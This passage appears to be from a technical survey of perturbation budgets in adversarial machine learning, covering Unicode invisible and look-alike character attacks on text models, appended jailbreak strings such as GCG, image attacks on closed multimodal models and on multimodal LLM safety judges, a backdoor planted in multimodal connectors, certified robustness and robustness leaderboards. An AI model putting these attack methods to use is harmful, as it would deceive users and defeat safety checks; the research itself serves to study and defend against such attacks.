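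To find out how common these cases are, he attacked the similarity measures by replacing at least three words in a sentence with their opposites and looking for sentences whose score stayed above the threshold. For comparison, he ran an ordinary attack that replaced words with synonyms under the same threshold. Across nine models and three datasets, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often at any given threshold.

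Morris takes this to suggest that most published examples are real failures of the attacked model. The evidence is indirect, because he counted the ordinary attack's successes as genuine without asking people, and thesaurus synonyms can be as wrong as "smithereens". His search for second-order examples also covered only opposites, and an encoder can make other mistakes.

Morris found that the Universal Sentence Encoder separated the two kinds of example better than BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, for all nine models. Yet BERTScore had done better on two of three collections of paraphrases and near-paraphrases, including one he built to resemble attacked sentences. A measure that does better on a fixed test may therefore do worse once an attack searches for its errors.

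LPIPS has the same weakness for images. Edit distance avoids it because an attacker can't trick a program into miscounting edits, but a change within the edit limit can still alter a sentence's meaning, as in the flight time example.

### Characters that nobody sees

Readers notice most misspellings, but they can miss look-alike characters. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), replacing characters with visually similar ones sharply lowered the performance of text models but affected people mildly or not at all.

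Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, went further and used changes that leave the displayed text identical or nearly so. They rely on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts. They tested four kinds of change and set the attacker a budget of up to five:

| Kind | What the attacker does | Characters per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
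| Invisible characters | Inserts a character with no visible shape | 1 |
| Look-alikes | Swaps a letter for its twin, such as a Latin for a Cyrillic "a" | 1 |
| Reorderings | Uses control characters so that the screen shows letters in a different order from the stored one | 10 |
| Deletions | Inserts a character followed by a backspace | 2 |

One unit can mean one edit or ten, depending on the kind of perturbation. The budget also doesn't measure visibility. Boucher and colleagues put 1,000 invisible characters into the title of their own paper, so its edit distance from the title that readers see is 1,000. The changed flight time is visible and could make someone miss a plane, but its edit distance is only 1.

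A few such characters can greatly change the input a model receives. Depending on the tokenizer, an affected word may become several unfamiliar pieces or a single "unknown" token. In 2021, replacing one letter of "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike made Google Translate return the Russian word for "father".

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models, using only the models' outputs. One model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a budget of five perturbations, they made it give an answer they had chosen up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about a third when they changed nothing. The highest success rates were 90.2% for a model that finds names in text and 79.2% for one that detects emotions. Invisible characters had no effect on these two models or on one that detects toxic comments, probably because their tokenizers discard them.

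They relied on the Unicode standard's lists of look-alikes and on one widely available font, and did not test visibility with readers. A font that lacks a character may show a box in its place. *Fall of Giants* had used invisible characters against commercial text services two months earlier. It reports that phishers used such characters in web links in 2018.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four kinds of change to source code that GPT models read. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested such texts on real phones and found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS.

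Unlike synonym swaps, many of these changes can be removed before the text reaches the model, because they add nothing a reader needs. A program can strip invisible characters, carry out the backspaces and put reordered letters into the order shown on screen. Look-alikes are harder to remove, because Unicode had 143,859 characters in 2021 and someone has to decide which ones to merge. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join, so a program can't always drop them.

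Boucher and colleagues discussed these remedies but tested only a more general one. They turned each text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. On a translation model, this stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misreads characters. They reused attacks made against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better by searching for look-alikes that the software misreads.

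### Certificates that count edits

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a model's answer. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the allowed changes. Edit distance provides one, as a norm does, but "the same meaning" is not defined exactly enough.

*RS-Del* (2023) gets its certificate by deleting parts of the input at random. The classifier removes each token with probability p, labels what is left, and repeats this many times. The most common label is the answer. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the original and altered texts then leave exactly the same remainder. The winning label's share of the vote, μ, can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. With two classes, the label keeps its majority as long as

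μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 1/2.

*RS-Del* proves that the same bound covers insertions and deletions. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.95, the proof covers five edits. Raising p to 0.99 would extend it to 59 edits, but only if the top label still received 95% of the votes when the classifier saw one token in a hundred.

*CERT-ED* (2024) applies this method to text classifiers, with the same deletion rate for every text. Huang and colleagues observe that long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and stay recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length. If the average text has 200 tokens and the basic rate is 0.9, a text of 800 tokens gets a rate of 0.975, and about 20 tokens remain in each. On four datasets, AdaptDel and a tuned version increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points.

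They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size amounts to only four or five more edits, because in a text of a few hundred tokens each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million. The certificates hold only with high probability, because the votes come from a sample. Certifying each text also takes several thousand runs of the model.

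Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, build a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each edited character. The gap between its two highest scores therefore shows how many edits it can withstand, and finding that gap takes one run of the model, with no sampling. On a collection of news articles, the classifier was correct and provably safe for 38.80% of texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. The method works only for convolutional networks, an older design than today's language models.

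For language models, *CluCERT* (2025) provides a certificate based on the number of tokens at which two texts differ. The certificate covers replacements but not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't cover the extra "new" in the film sentence.

All these proofs can guarantee the wrong thing, as the proof for MNIST digits did. A classifier certified against one inserted word must give the same verdict on "The film was great" and "The film was not great". Five edits are less likely to reverse the opinion of a long review, so certifying against edits makes more sense there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for a limit on how much the meaning changes. Invisible characters cause the opposite problem, because an attacker can insert far more of them than any certificate covers without readers seeing a difference. They have to be cleaned out of the text before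 the edits are counted.

### Text added to a prompt

Some attacks add text and leave the original unchanged. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* mentions an early case in which Jia and Liang misled question-answering models by adding grammatical but irrelevant paragraphs to the stories they were asked about. Attacks on chatbots often append a string to a request, as GCG does.

These attacks usually limit only the length of the added text, for example to 20 tokens. Edit distance counts 20 appended tokens as 20 insertions, just as it would if the attacker had scattered them through the request. The limit keeps the search manageable and makes results comparable, but it doesn't measure how visible the added text is. Tokens also have no equivalent of volume, which an attacker can lower when adding a sound before a recording.

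Researchers who study such strings generally don't claim that the strings would go unnoticed, and often they have no reason to. Someone who types a request into a chatbot is the only person who reads it, so the string can be gibberish. The request itself must stay intact, because an answer to some other question is of no use to the attacker. If the added text sits in a document that other people read, they may well notice it, so the attacker must also meet the non-suspicion condition.

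## Budgets for models that take several kinds of input

Many current models accept a written question together with a picture or a recording, and an attacker may be able to change more than one of them. Jain and colleagues write the usual limit for such attacks as

‖δ_i‖_p ≤ ε_i for every input i,

where δ_i is the perturbation of input i, ε_i is the budget for that input, and p is 0, 1, 2 or infinity. The attacker may combine any permitted change to the picture with any permitted change to the recording and the text.

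### Separate limits

The formula treats whole inputs the way an L-infinity budget treats pixels. Each input has its own allowance, and using up one does not reduce the others. The same condition can be written as

max(‖δ₁‖/ε₁, ‖δ₂‖/ε₂, …) ≤ 1.

If these fractions instead had to sum to at most 1, an attacker who used half of the image budget could use at most half of the text budget.

Since the attacker may leave any input unchanged, the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best attack on a single input, and it can be stronger. Suppose a model chooses a caption for a photograph by score, and the right caption leads by 0.10. The worst permitted change to the photograph reduces the lead by 0.06, and the worst permitted change to the caption reduces it by 0.07. Neither change alone eliminates the lead, but if their effects add, the right caption ends up 0.03 behind.

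Testing one type of input at a time gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy under the joint budget. If image attacks fool a model on 30 of 100 examples and text attacks fool it on 20, the best joint attack fools it on at least 30, or at least 50 if the two groups don't overlap. The joint attack may also succeed on examples where neither attack works alone.

### An image, a clip and one word

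Suppose a model receives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a five-second clip of speech with an RMS level of 0.1, and the question "Is the man in the photo speaking?" The attacker may change the photograph by up to 8/255 in L-infinity norm, must keep the clip's SNR at 20 dB or more, and may replace one word of the question.

The SNR is not a norm, but for this clip a minimum of 20 dB is the same as an L2 budget of 2.83.

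| Input | Budget | Half the budget | What the full budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 8/255 | 4/255 | Changing all 150,528 values by up to 8 steps |
| Clip | 20 dB | 26 dB | Adding noise with a tenth of the speech's amplitude |
| Question | 1 word | – | Replacing any one of seven words |

These budgets have no common unit, and no experiment can halve all three, because a single word substitution cannot be halved. Joining all the numbers into one long vector, with a one-hot vector for each word, would allow a single L2 budget, but that budget would not limit each input separately. The largest permitted perturbations have L2 norms of 12.2 for the photograph, 2.83 for the clip and 1.41 for the substituted word, which give a joint norm of 12.6. An attacker with a joint budget of 12.6 could leave the photograph and the clip unchanged and replace 79 words, far more than the question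 contains.

Counting the permitted versions of each input doesn't help either. If we ignore the box constraint, the number of 8-bit photographs within the budget has about 185,000 digits, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about 350,000 versions of the question. Yet replacing "man" with "woman" in the question may change the correct answer, while most of the permitted photographs still show the same man.

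The budgets also differ in what they preserve. The image budget is meant to preserve the label and usually does. The SNR limit does not stop people from hearing the noise, and the one-word limit does not preserve the meaning. But in the untargeted attack that Jain and colleagues define, the attacker maximises the loss against a single true output. This is valid only if the same answer stays correct for every permitted combination of changes, which may be untrue once "woman" has replaced "man".

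Whether an image budget preserves the correct answer can also depend on the question. A perturbation that leaves a car easy to recognise may still obscure its licence plate number. This is harmless if the question is about the car's colour, but not if it is about the number.

### Which inputs researchers perturb

Most researchers perturb only one kind of input, usually the image, so they don't have to compare budgets between different kinds. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues describe in detail, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 7 use purely non-visual inputs.

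Keeping the text fixed is often realistic. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade images for quality or safety. Whoever submits an image controls its pixels but cannot change the description it should match, the safety policy or the scoring instructions. The threat model therefore needs only an image budget, which the paper sets at 8/255.

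*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2025) also keeps the prompt fixed. In one experiment, the attacker can set the pixels in the central 224 by 224 square of a 1,024 by 576 screenshot to any value. This is like an L0 budget of 8.5% of the pixels, except that the attacker can't choose which ones to change.

In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set budgets for images, audio and text, but they perturb only one of the three at a time. A connector is a small network that converts the output of an image or sound encoder into a form a language model can use. They show that someone who distributes a tampered connector can plant in it a fixed response that perturbed inputs trigger.

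The image budgets are 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and the audio and text budgets are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These budgets limit different quantities, although the largest are numerically close (32/255 is about 0.125). The image budget limits changes to pixels, and the audio budget limits changes to features computed from the sound, probably a spectrogram. The text budget limits shifts in the embeddings of ImageBind, an encoder for several kinds of input, not the number of changed words or characters.

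The formula ‖δ‖ ≤ ε does not specify which norm to use, and the choice matters a great deal for text. Suppose a text embedding has 1,024 coordinates and length 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.03 in size. An L2 budget of 0.1 would let the attacker shift the embedding by up to a tenth of its length. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 would allow a shift of up to 3.2 times its length, enough to replace it with a completely different vector.

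In the threat model, the attacker submits inputs through the system's ordinary interface, which does not accept altered embeddings, so Wang, Bai and colleagues describe the text experiment as a diagnostic in embedding space.

When the response was planted with audio in PandaGPT, one of the models tested, perturbed images triggered the exact phrase 74.5% of the time and perturbed text triggered it 98.5% of the time. This difference does not show that text is the weaker input, because the image and text budgets measure different things.

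### Robust encoders for images and text

CLIP uses two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, to place pictures and captions in the same embedding space. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. Many multimodal models and image generators reuse one of the two encoders, so they can inherit its weaknesses.

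Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, describe two earlier ways of making the image encoder robust. TeCoA trains it to classify perturbed images correctly from a given set of labels. This works for that task, but the encoder generalises poorly to other classification tasks and works less well inside a larger model. FARE needs no labels. It starts from the original encoder g₀ and trains a new encoder g by minimising the largest value of

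‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε.

The new encoder g therefore learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder g₀ gave the clean one. A language model trained with g₀ can then use g with little loss of performance on clean images.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply the same idea to text with a method called LEAF. It keeps the embedding of a sentence misspelled by up to k character edits close to the original embedding of the correct sentence.

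FARE limits the attacker's changes to pixels and LEAF limits changes to characters, but both measure the damage in the same embedding space. If the two limits were chosen to move the embeddings equally far, to make the budgets comparable, they would depend on the encoder. A more robust encoder's embeddings move less for the same change, so it would need to be tested with larger changes, and two models could no longer be tested under the same budget.

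Even a one-character budget can be too large for text, since a single edit can turn "cat" into "car". An encoder that learned to ignore this difference would be worse at telling pictures of cats from pictures of cars. During training, LEAF therefore excludes edits that create new English words. Without this rule, the text training lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%.

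Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply the rule when they test image retrieval and image generation, but not when they test classification. A one-character budget therefore allows different changes in different parts of the paper.

The experiments covered all four pairings of ordinary and robust encoders on ImageNet photographs and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The image attack had an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and the text attack had a budget of one character.

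| Image encoder | Text encoder | Photographs, unaltered | Photographs, attacked | News, unaltered | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making one encoder robust does almost nothing against attacks on the other. Making both robust costs about four points of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

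In the first row, accuracy falls to zero on photographs but only to 44.7% on news. This gap depends on the budgets, so it doesn't establish that the ordinary text encoder is more robust than the image encoder. When the attacker may change four characters, accuracy on news with the ordinary text encoder is also close to zero.

The robust encoders also helped when Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP to find pictures from misspelled queries. The ordinary encoders ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of unaltered queries and 30.7% of queries with two changed characters. The robust pair did so for 48.7% and 40.2%, respectively.

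In all these tests, the attacker changes either the image or the text, so the last row of the table gives two separate accuracies, neither measured under the joint constraint. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoders separately and say that attacks on both inputs at once might still work, but they did not test any.

### Larger image budgets

Even when only the image is perturbed, an attack's success rate depends strongly on ε. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They used only transfer attacks, computing the perturbations on openly available image encoders. On 100 pairs of images, the average success rate against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4% at ε = 4/255, 28% at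 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. They describe the largest budget as far above what researchers usually consider imperceptible.

The average combines very different success rates for individual models. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 43% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 55% against Gemini 3 Flash and 82% against Claude Opus 4.6.

The definition of success matters about as much as ε. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the similarity between a model's descriptions of the altered and target pictures, and counted a rating above 0.5 as a success. In their main test, with 1,000 pairs at 16/255, the average success rate for the same three models was 57%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised it to 85%, a bigger increase than they got from doubling the budget to 32/255.

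A weak search can also reduce an attack's success rate as much as a smaller budget does. With 50 steps instead of 300, the attack succeeded 29% of the time at 16/255, about the same as the full attack at 8/255. Four older attacks with the full budget of 16/255 succeeded on at most 1% of pairs against any of the six closed models in the main comparison.

In the study of judges, a larger budget helped much less. Wang and colleagues report that the gains from their attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B levelled off above 12/255. This is probably because the scores had little room left to rise. At 8/255, the four scoring methods in this comparison already gave the altered images between 93 and 97 points out of 100.

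The gains of two weaker attacks even shrank as the budget grew. The attacks themselves must be the cause, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. Wang, Pang and colleagues suggest that larger changes leave visible flaws, which lower the judges' scores. The weaker attacks also did not maximise the judge's score directly. One was designed to make the model repeat the text that the image should match, and pushing harder towards that goal may lower the score.

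Yuan and colleagues attacked models they could not inspect, whereas Wang, Pang and colleagues had full access to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they transferred their images to GPT-5, scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points out of 100. Gains this small hardly support their claim of robust transfer.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki found the same difference between full access and transfer. They tried to make models incoherent by raising the entropy of the next token, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible continuations. They divided the entropy with the attacked image by the entropy with a clean copy or with a copy containing random noise, whichever was higher. A ratio of 1 means that the attack had no additional effect.

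| L-infinity budget | Mean ratio, models used to make the perturbation | Mean ratio, models held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 5.08 | 1.65 |

These averages are for the best settings they tried. The smaller budget is about two and a half steps of an 8-bit file. It more than doubled the entropy on models that the attacker could inspect but had little effect on the others. It did not confuse any of the closed models they tested. This agrees with the 4% that Yuan and colleagues found at 4/255, a slightly larger budget.

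An L-infinity budget of 1.0 sets no limit, because every pixel can take any value. At this setting, GPT-5.1 and three other closed models described scenes that had nothing to do with the image. Gemini 3.0 described the image as static or noise, which Hoscilowicz and Janicki count as a failed attack. The experiment shows that some models misread meaningless images, but it provides little evidence about the effect of small changes to a real one.

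### Measuring ε before or after preprocessing

Before an image reaches the neural network, software usually resizes it and rescales its pixel values, and may also crop it. A website or app may already have compressed it. An ε therefore limits the change at one point in this sequence, and the same number can permit different changes at another point.

Suppose a program halves the width and height of an image by averaging each block of four pixels. If the attacker raises all four pixels by 8/255, the average also rises by 8/255. If the attacker raises two and lowers the other two by the same amount, the average stays the same and the network receives no perturbation. Raising only one pixel by 32/255 also raises the average by 8/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 after resizing therefore allows changes of 32/255 to individual pixels in the full-size image that people see.

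Rescaling the input also changes the numerical value of the budget. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 at the network's input. A researcher who mistakenly applied the 8/255 budget after this step would allow changes of only 2/255 in the image.

Changes in the part of an image that is cropped out use up some of an L0, L1 or L2 budget but never reach the network. Resizing after the crop also moves the remaining pixels, so a perturbation designed for particular positions may lose some of its effect. Compression such as JPEG discards fine detail, which may include much of the adversarial noise.

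Wang, Pang and colleagues measured how much four kinds of processing weakened their attack on Qwen2.5-VL. Under one scoring method, unaltered images averaged 75.4 points. They also tested a version of the attack that accounts for the processing while searching for a perturbation.

| Processing after the attack | Score under the ordinary attack | Score when the attack anticipates processing |
|---|---|---|
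| None | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| JPEG compression | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Blur | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random crop | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 79.3 | – |

Random cropping removed about two thirds of the ordinary attack's gain, but very little of the gain from an attack that anticipated the cropping. The 75.4 figure is for unaltered images without any processing, so the processing itself may account for some of the differences. Still, an evaluation that applies the processing only after the attack has finished can make a model look far more robust than it is.

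Yuan and colleagues set ε after shrinking their source images to 224 by 224 pixels, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki set it after resizing a website screenshot to 448 by 448. In both studies, ε excludes the changes caused by resizing, although someone who knows the original might notice the lost detail before any adversarial noise. The closed models then apply their own preprocessing, so outside researchers know the size of the perturbation they submitted but not how much of it reached the network.

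Text budgets depend on preprocessing in the same way. If a program strips inserted invisible characters before the model reads the text, those characters count toward the edit distance measured before stripping but not after.

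## How the choice of budget changes a robustness score

A robust accuracy of 60% is one point on a curve. The whole curve gives the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly at each ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs),

where d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, and d(x) = 0 if the model is wrong without any attack. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. It can only fall from there, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

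Two curves can cross. Here are two invented models:

| L-infinity budget | Model A (hypothetical) | Model B (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| 2/255 | 85% | 78% |
| 4/255 | 72% | 68% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 52% |
| 16/255 | 5% | 20% |

A paper that tested only at 4/255 would correctly report that A leads by four points at that budget, and one that tested only at 8/255 would correctly report that B leads by twelve.

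Dong and colleagues found such reversals among the 16 image classifiers they tested, and warned against calling one defence more robust than another on the basis of a single setting. The defences came from papers whose budgets ranged from 2/255 for a certified CIFAR-10 model to 16/255 for three ImageNet models. The order could also change with the number of steps in the attack, so they plotted accuracy against attack effort too. If one defence falls to 0% accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100, they call the second more resistant. The second does take more effort to break, but an attacker who can run 100 iterations defeats both.

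At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Turning a CIFAR-10 image grey requires a change with an L2 norm of at most 27.7 and an L1 norm of at most 1,536, so the same check works at those budgets.

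### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy at one fixed budget. It measures this mainly with AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs.

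In April 2026, the best score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, compared with the 46% they measured themselves. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best L-infinity score RobustBench listed that month was 42.66%, from a network with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

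RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best L2 score of 80.53% at a budget of 0.5 in late 2020. The best L-infinity score at that time was 65.87%, from the same paper and with the same network design. The 15-point gap shows that the L2 budget is more lenient than the L-infinity budget for networks trained to meet them, not that L2 attacks are easier to resist. A larger L2 budget would close the gap.

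RobustBench has no leaderboard for L1 or L0. Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, which scores about 60% at a budget of 12, is a reasonable reference point for L1. L0 has no customary budget.

The leaderboard also has a real example of crossing curves. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leader. At 8/255 it scores 69.71%, four points lower than the leader. The curves must therefore cross between 0 and 8/255, but the leaderboard doesn't show where.

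AutoAttack sometimes misses perturbations, and RobustBench then lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found:

| Defence | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse would rank first instead of second if AutoAttack were the only attack used. It alters the network's internal activations, which makes gradients less useful, and an attack that replaced those gradients with an approximation found perturbations that AutoAttack had missed. For the neural ODE, some of the evidence that AutoAttack missed came from perturbations made on the network its developers had started from. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues described.

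Even a rounding difference in ε can change the ranking when scores on the list are this close. Seven entries use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of them scores 53.57% and ranks just above two entries that score 53.51% and 53.42% at 8/255. Its accuracy is 35 points lower at 7.9/255 than with no attack. If accuracy fell linearly with ε, raising the budget to 8/255 would lower its score by another 0.4 points and move it below both entries.

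### Whole curves instead of single scores

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured full curves of accuracy against ε for 30 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. They ran several minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images for each network and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The sizes of these perturbations give the accuracy at every ε, whereas AutoAttack would need a new run for each value.

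The mix of attacks was chosen using 17 of the networks and tested on the other 13, with 12,000 passes through the network allowed for each image. At the usual L2 budgets, it brought accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack did on all 13, and 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet network, the score fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L1, the mix brought accuracy 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack on average, but under L-infinity AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. The L-infinity scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore look fairly reliable for networks like these, while some L2 scores on ImageNet are too high. All the attacks in the mix use gradients, so it could miss weaknesses in defences that interfere with gradients.

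Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two. Rankings probably change less between the budgets people actually use, because the ten budgets range from ones where the attack succeeds on few images to ones where it succeeds on most.

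Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two networks even when the gap between them is large. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on L-infinity perturbations keeps 70.3% accuracy, while one that Maini and colleagues trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations keeps 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network is more accurate.

Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues say they observed only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose order reverses beyond the customary budget, but their results suggest there are more. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues leads one by Gowal and colleagues, 67.9% to 66.7%. Yet the area under the Gowal network's curve is about 5% larger, so that network must be ahead at some other budgets, probably larger ones.

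Scionis and colleagues base their own ranking, the Defense Optimality Index, on this area. Each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 up to d(x), where N is the number of images, so the area is the average of d(x). They divide it by the area for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best network in the pool. They present the index as a way to rank networks without choosing an ε.

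That is true only in a narrow sense, because the average gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which every network in the pool misclassifies every image. In the hypothetical table, joining the points with straight lines gives A an average accuracy of 70.1% between 0 and 8/255, against 68.6% for B. Between 0 and 16/255, B leads by 52.3% to 46.3%, so the ranking now depends on the choice of range instead of the choice of ε. The best CIFAR-10 networks still classify about two thirds of images correctly at 8/255, so much of the area under their curves comes from larger budgets, where more of the altered images no longer match their labels. The curves are more useful than the index because readers can look up the budget that matters to them.

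The curves can also save computation when comparing networks, because more attack effort can only lower a measured curve. If a new network's curve after a low-compute attack is already below an older network's curve after a high-compute one, further attacks on the new network cannot raise its curve above the older network's.

### The ceiling on a score

Robust accuracy counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the original label, even if the attack has changed what the picture shows, so a sensible model can't reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score 90.46% on the images used to attack their network. The network scored 73.71%, which leaves about 17 points for improvement rather than the 26 points between its score and 100%.

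Another way to adjust the score is to leave out the 727 images judged invalid. The network was right on 7,371 of the remaining 9,273, or 79.5%. This figure is a little too high, because only the network's errors were checked for invalid images. Some of the 7,371 may also have lost their original label, and on those the network's "correct" answer would be a mistake.

The 90.46% figure isn't a fixed target for other models, because each attack produces different images. But a score well above human accuracy on the same images would be a bad sign, because the model would have to be giving the original label to images in which people see something else, as the over-robust MNIST models did.

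The highest robustness score any model can reach also falls as ε grows. If two images have different labels and ε is at least half the distance between them, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both. No model can be robust on both images, because it can give the halfway image only one label.

### Attacks under a different norm

A leaderboard for one norm says little about the others. Scionis and colleagues tested all 20 of their CIFAR-10 networks at the customary budgets for L1, L2 and L-infinity. These five show the range:

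| Trained under | Accuracy at L1 = 12 | At L2 = 0.5 | At L-infinity = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| L0 (120 pixels) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The first two rows are the best comparison, because both networks are ResNet-18s from the same paper. The L-infinity network scores 13 points higher than the other under L-infinity, but 39 points lower under L1 and 12 points lower under L2. The L0 network, one of two by Zhong and colleagues, has the highest index of the 20 networks under L0 but ranks eighteenth under each of the other norms.

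On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training also protects against L2 attacks, under which an ordinary network in the table scores 0% and the L-infinity network 65.3%. This contradicts what Croce and Hein wrote in 2019, citing several earlier studies, that networks trained under L-infinity were no more robust than ordinary ones to small perturbations in other norms. Dong and colleagues had also seen adversarial training help against attacks it was not designed for. L-infinity training may help so much here because an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 usually spreads most of its change over many pixels, altering each by much less than 8/255. An L1 attack tends to make a few large changes that the network never met in training. When Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks, none of the L1 perturbations fell in the L-infinity ball.

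A guarantee at 8/255 would cover only a sixteenth of the L2 budget, so most of the 65.3% comes from how networks behave in practice rather than from the geometry of the norm balls.

### Robustness to several norms at once

When Croce and Hein wrote their paper, they knew of only two works that had shown real resistance to attacks under several norms, and neither included a proof of it. One, by Schott and colleagues, was limited to MNIST, and the other was by Tramèr and Boneh (2019).

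The usual approach is to train on perturbations from every norm. The network of Maini and colleagues in the table was trained this way, and it does not score very low in any column. But the network trained only under L1 does better under L1 and L2 and almost as well under L-infinity. The L1 perturbations available to Maini and colleagues were weak, so this is not a fair test of multi-norm training. Still, it shows that the norms used in training are a poor guide to a network's robustness scores.

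Wang, Mo and colleagues (*Generalist++*, 2025) describe a trade-off in which improving robustness under L-infinity usually reduces it under L2. To address this, they train a separate copy of the network for each norm, periodically average the copies' parameters, and restart every copy from the average. They report a better balance than earlier methods achieved. The two ResNet-18s in the table fit the trade-off, since each scores higher than the other under the norm it was trained for.

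The conflict is sharper when the list includes changes that are not small in any norm. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) considered 21 attacks, including attacks bounded in the three norms, simulated snow and fog, blur and JPEG artefacts. In a preliminary test, they took a CIFAR-10 network trained under L-infinity, tuned it briefly against one attack after another, and measured how each round changed its robustness to the others. Tuning against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other kinds, but tuning against most of those other kinds reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

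The changes in robust accuracy across the whole grid of attacks added up to −0.355, or minus 35.5 percentage points, so training against one attack at a time reduced robustness overall. The exact total means little outside this experiment, because adding or removing an attack would change it. The proposed method picks one attack at each training step, favouring those that have recently improved overall robustness.

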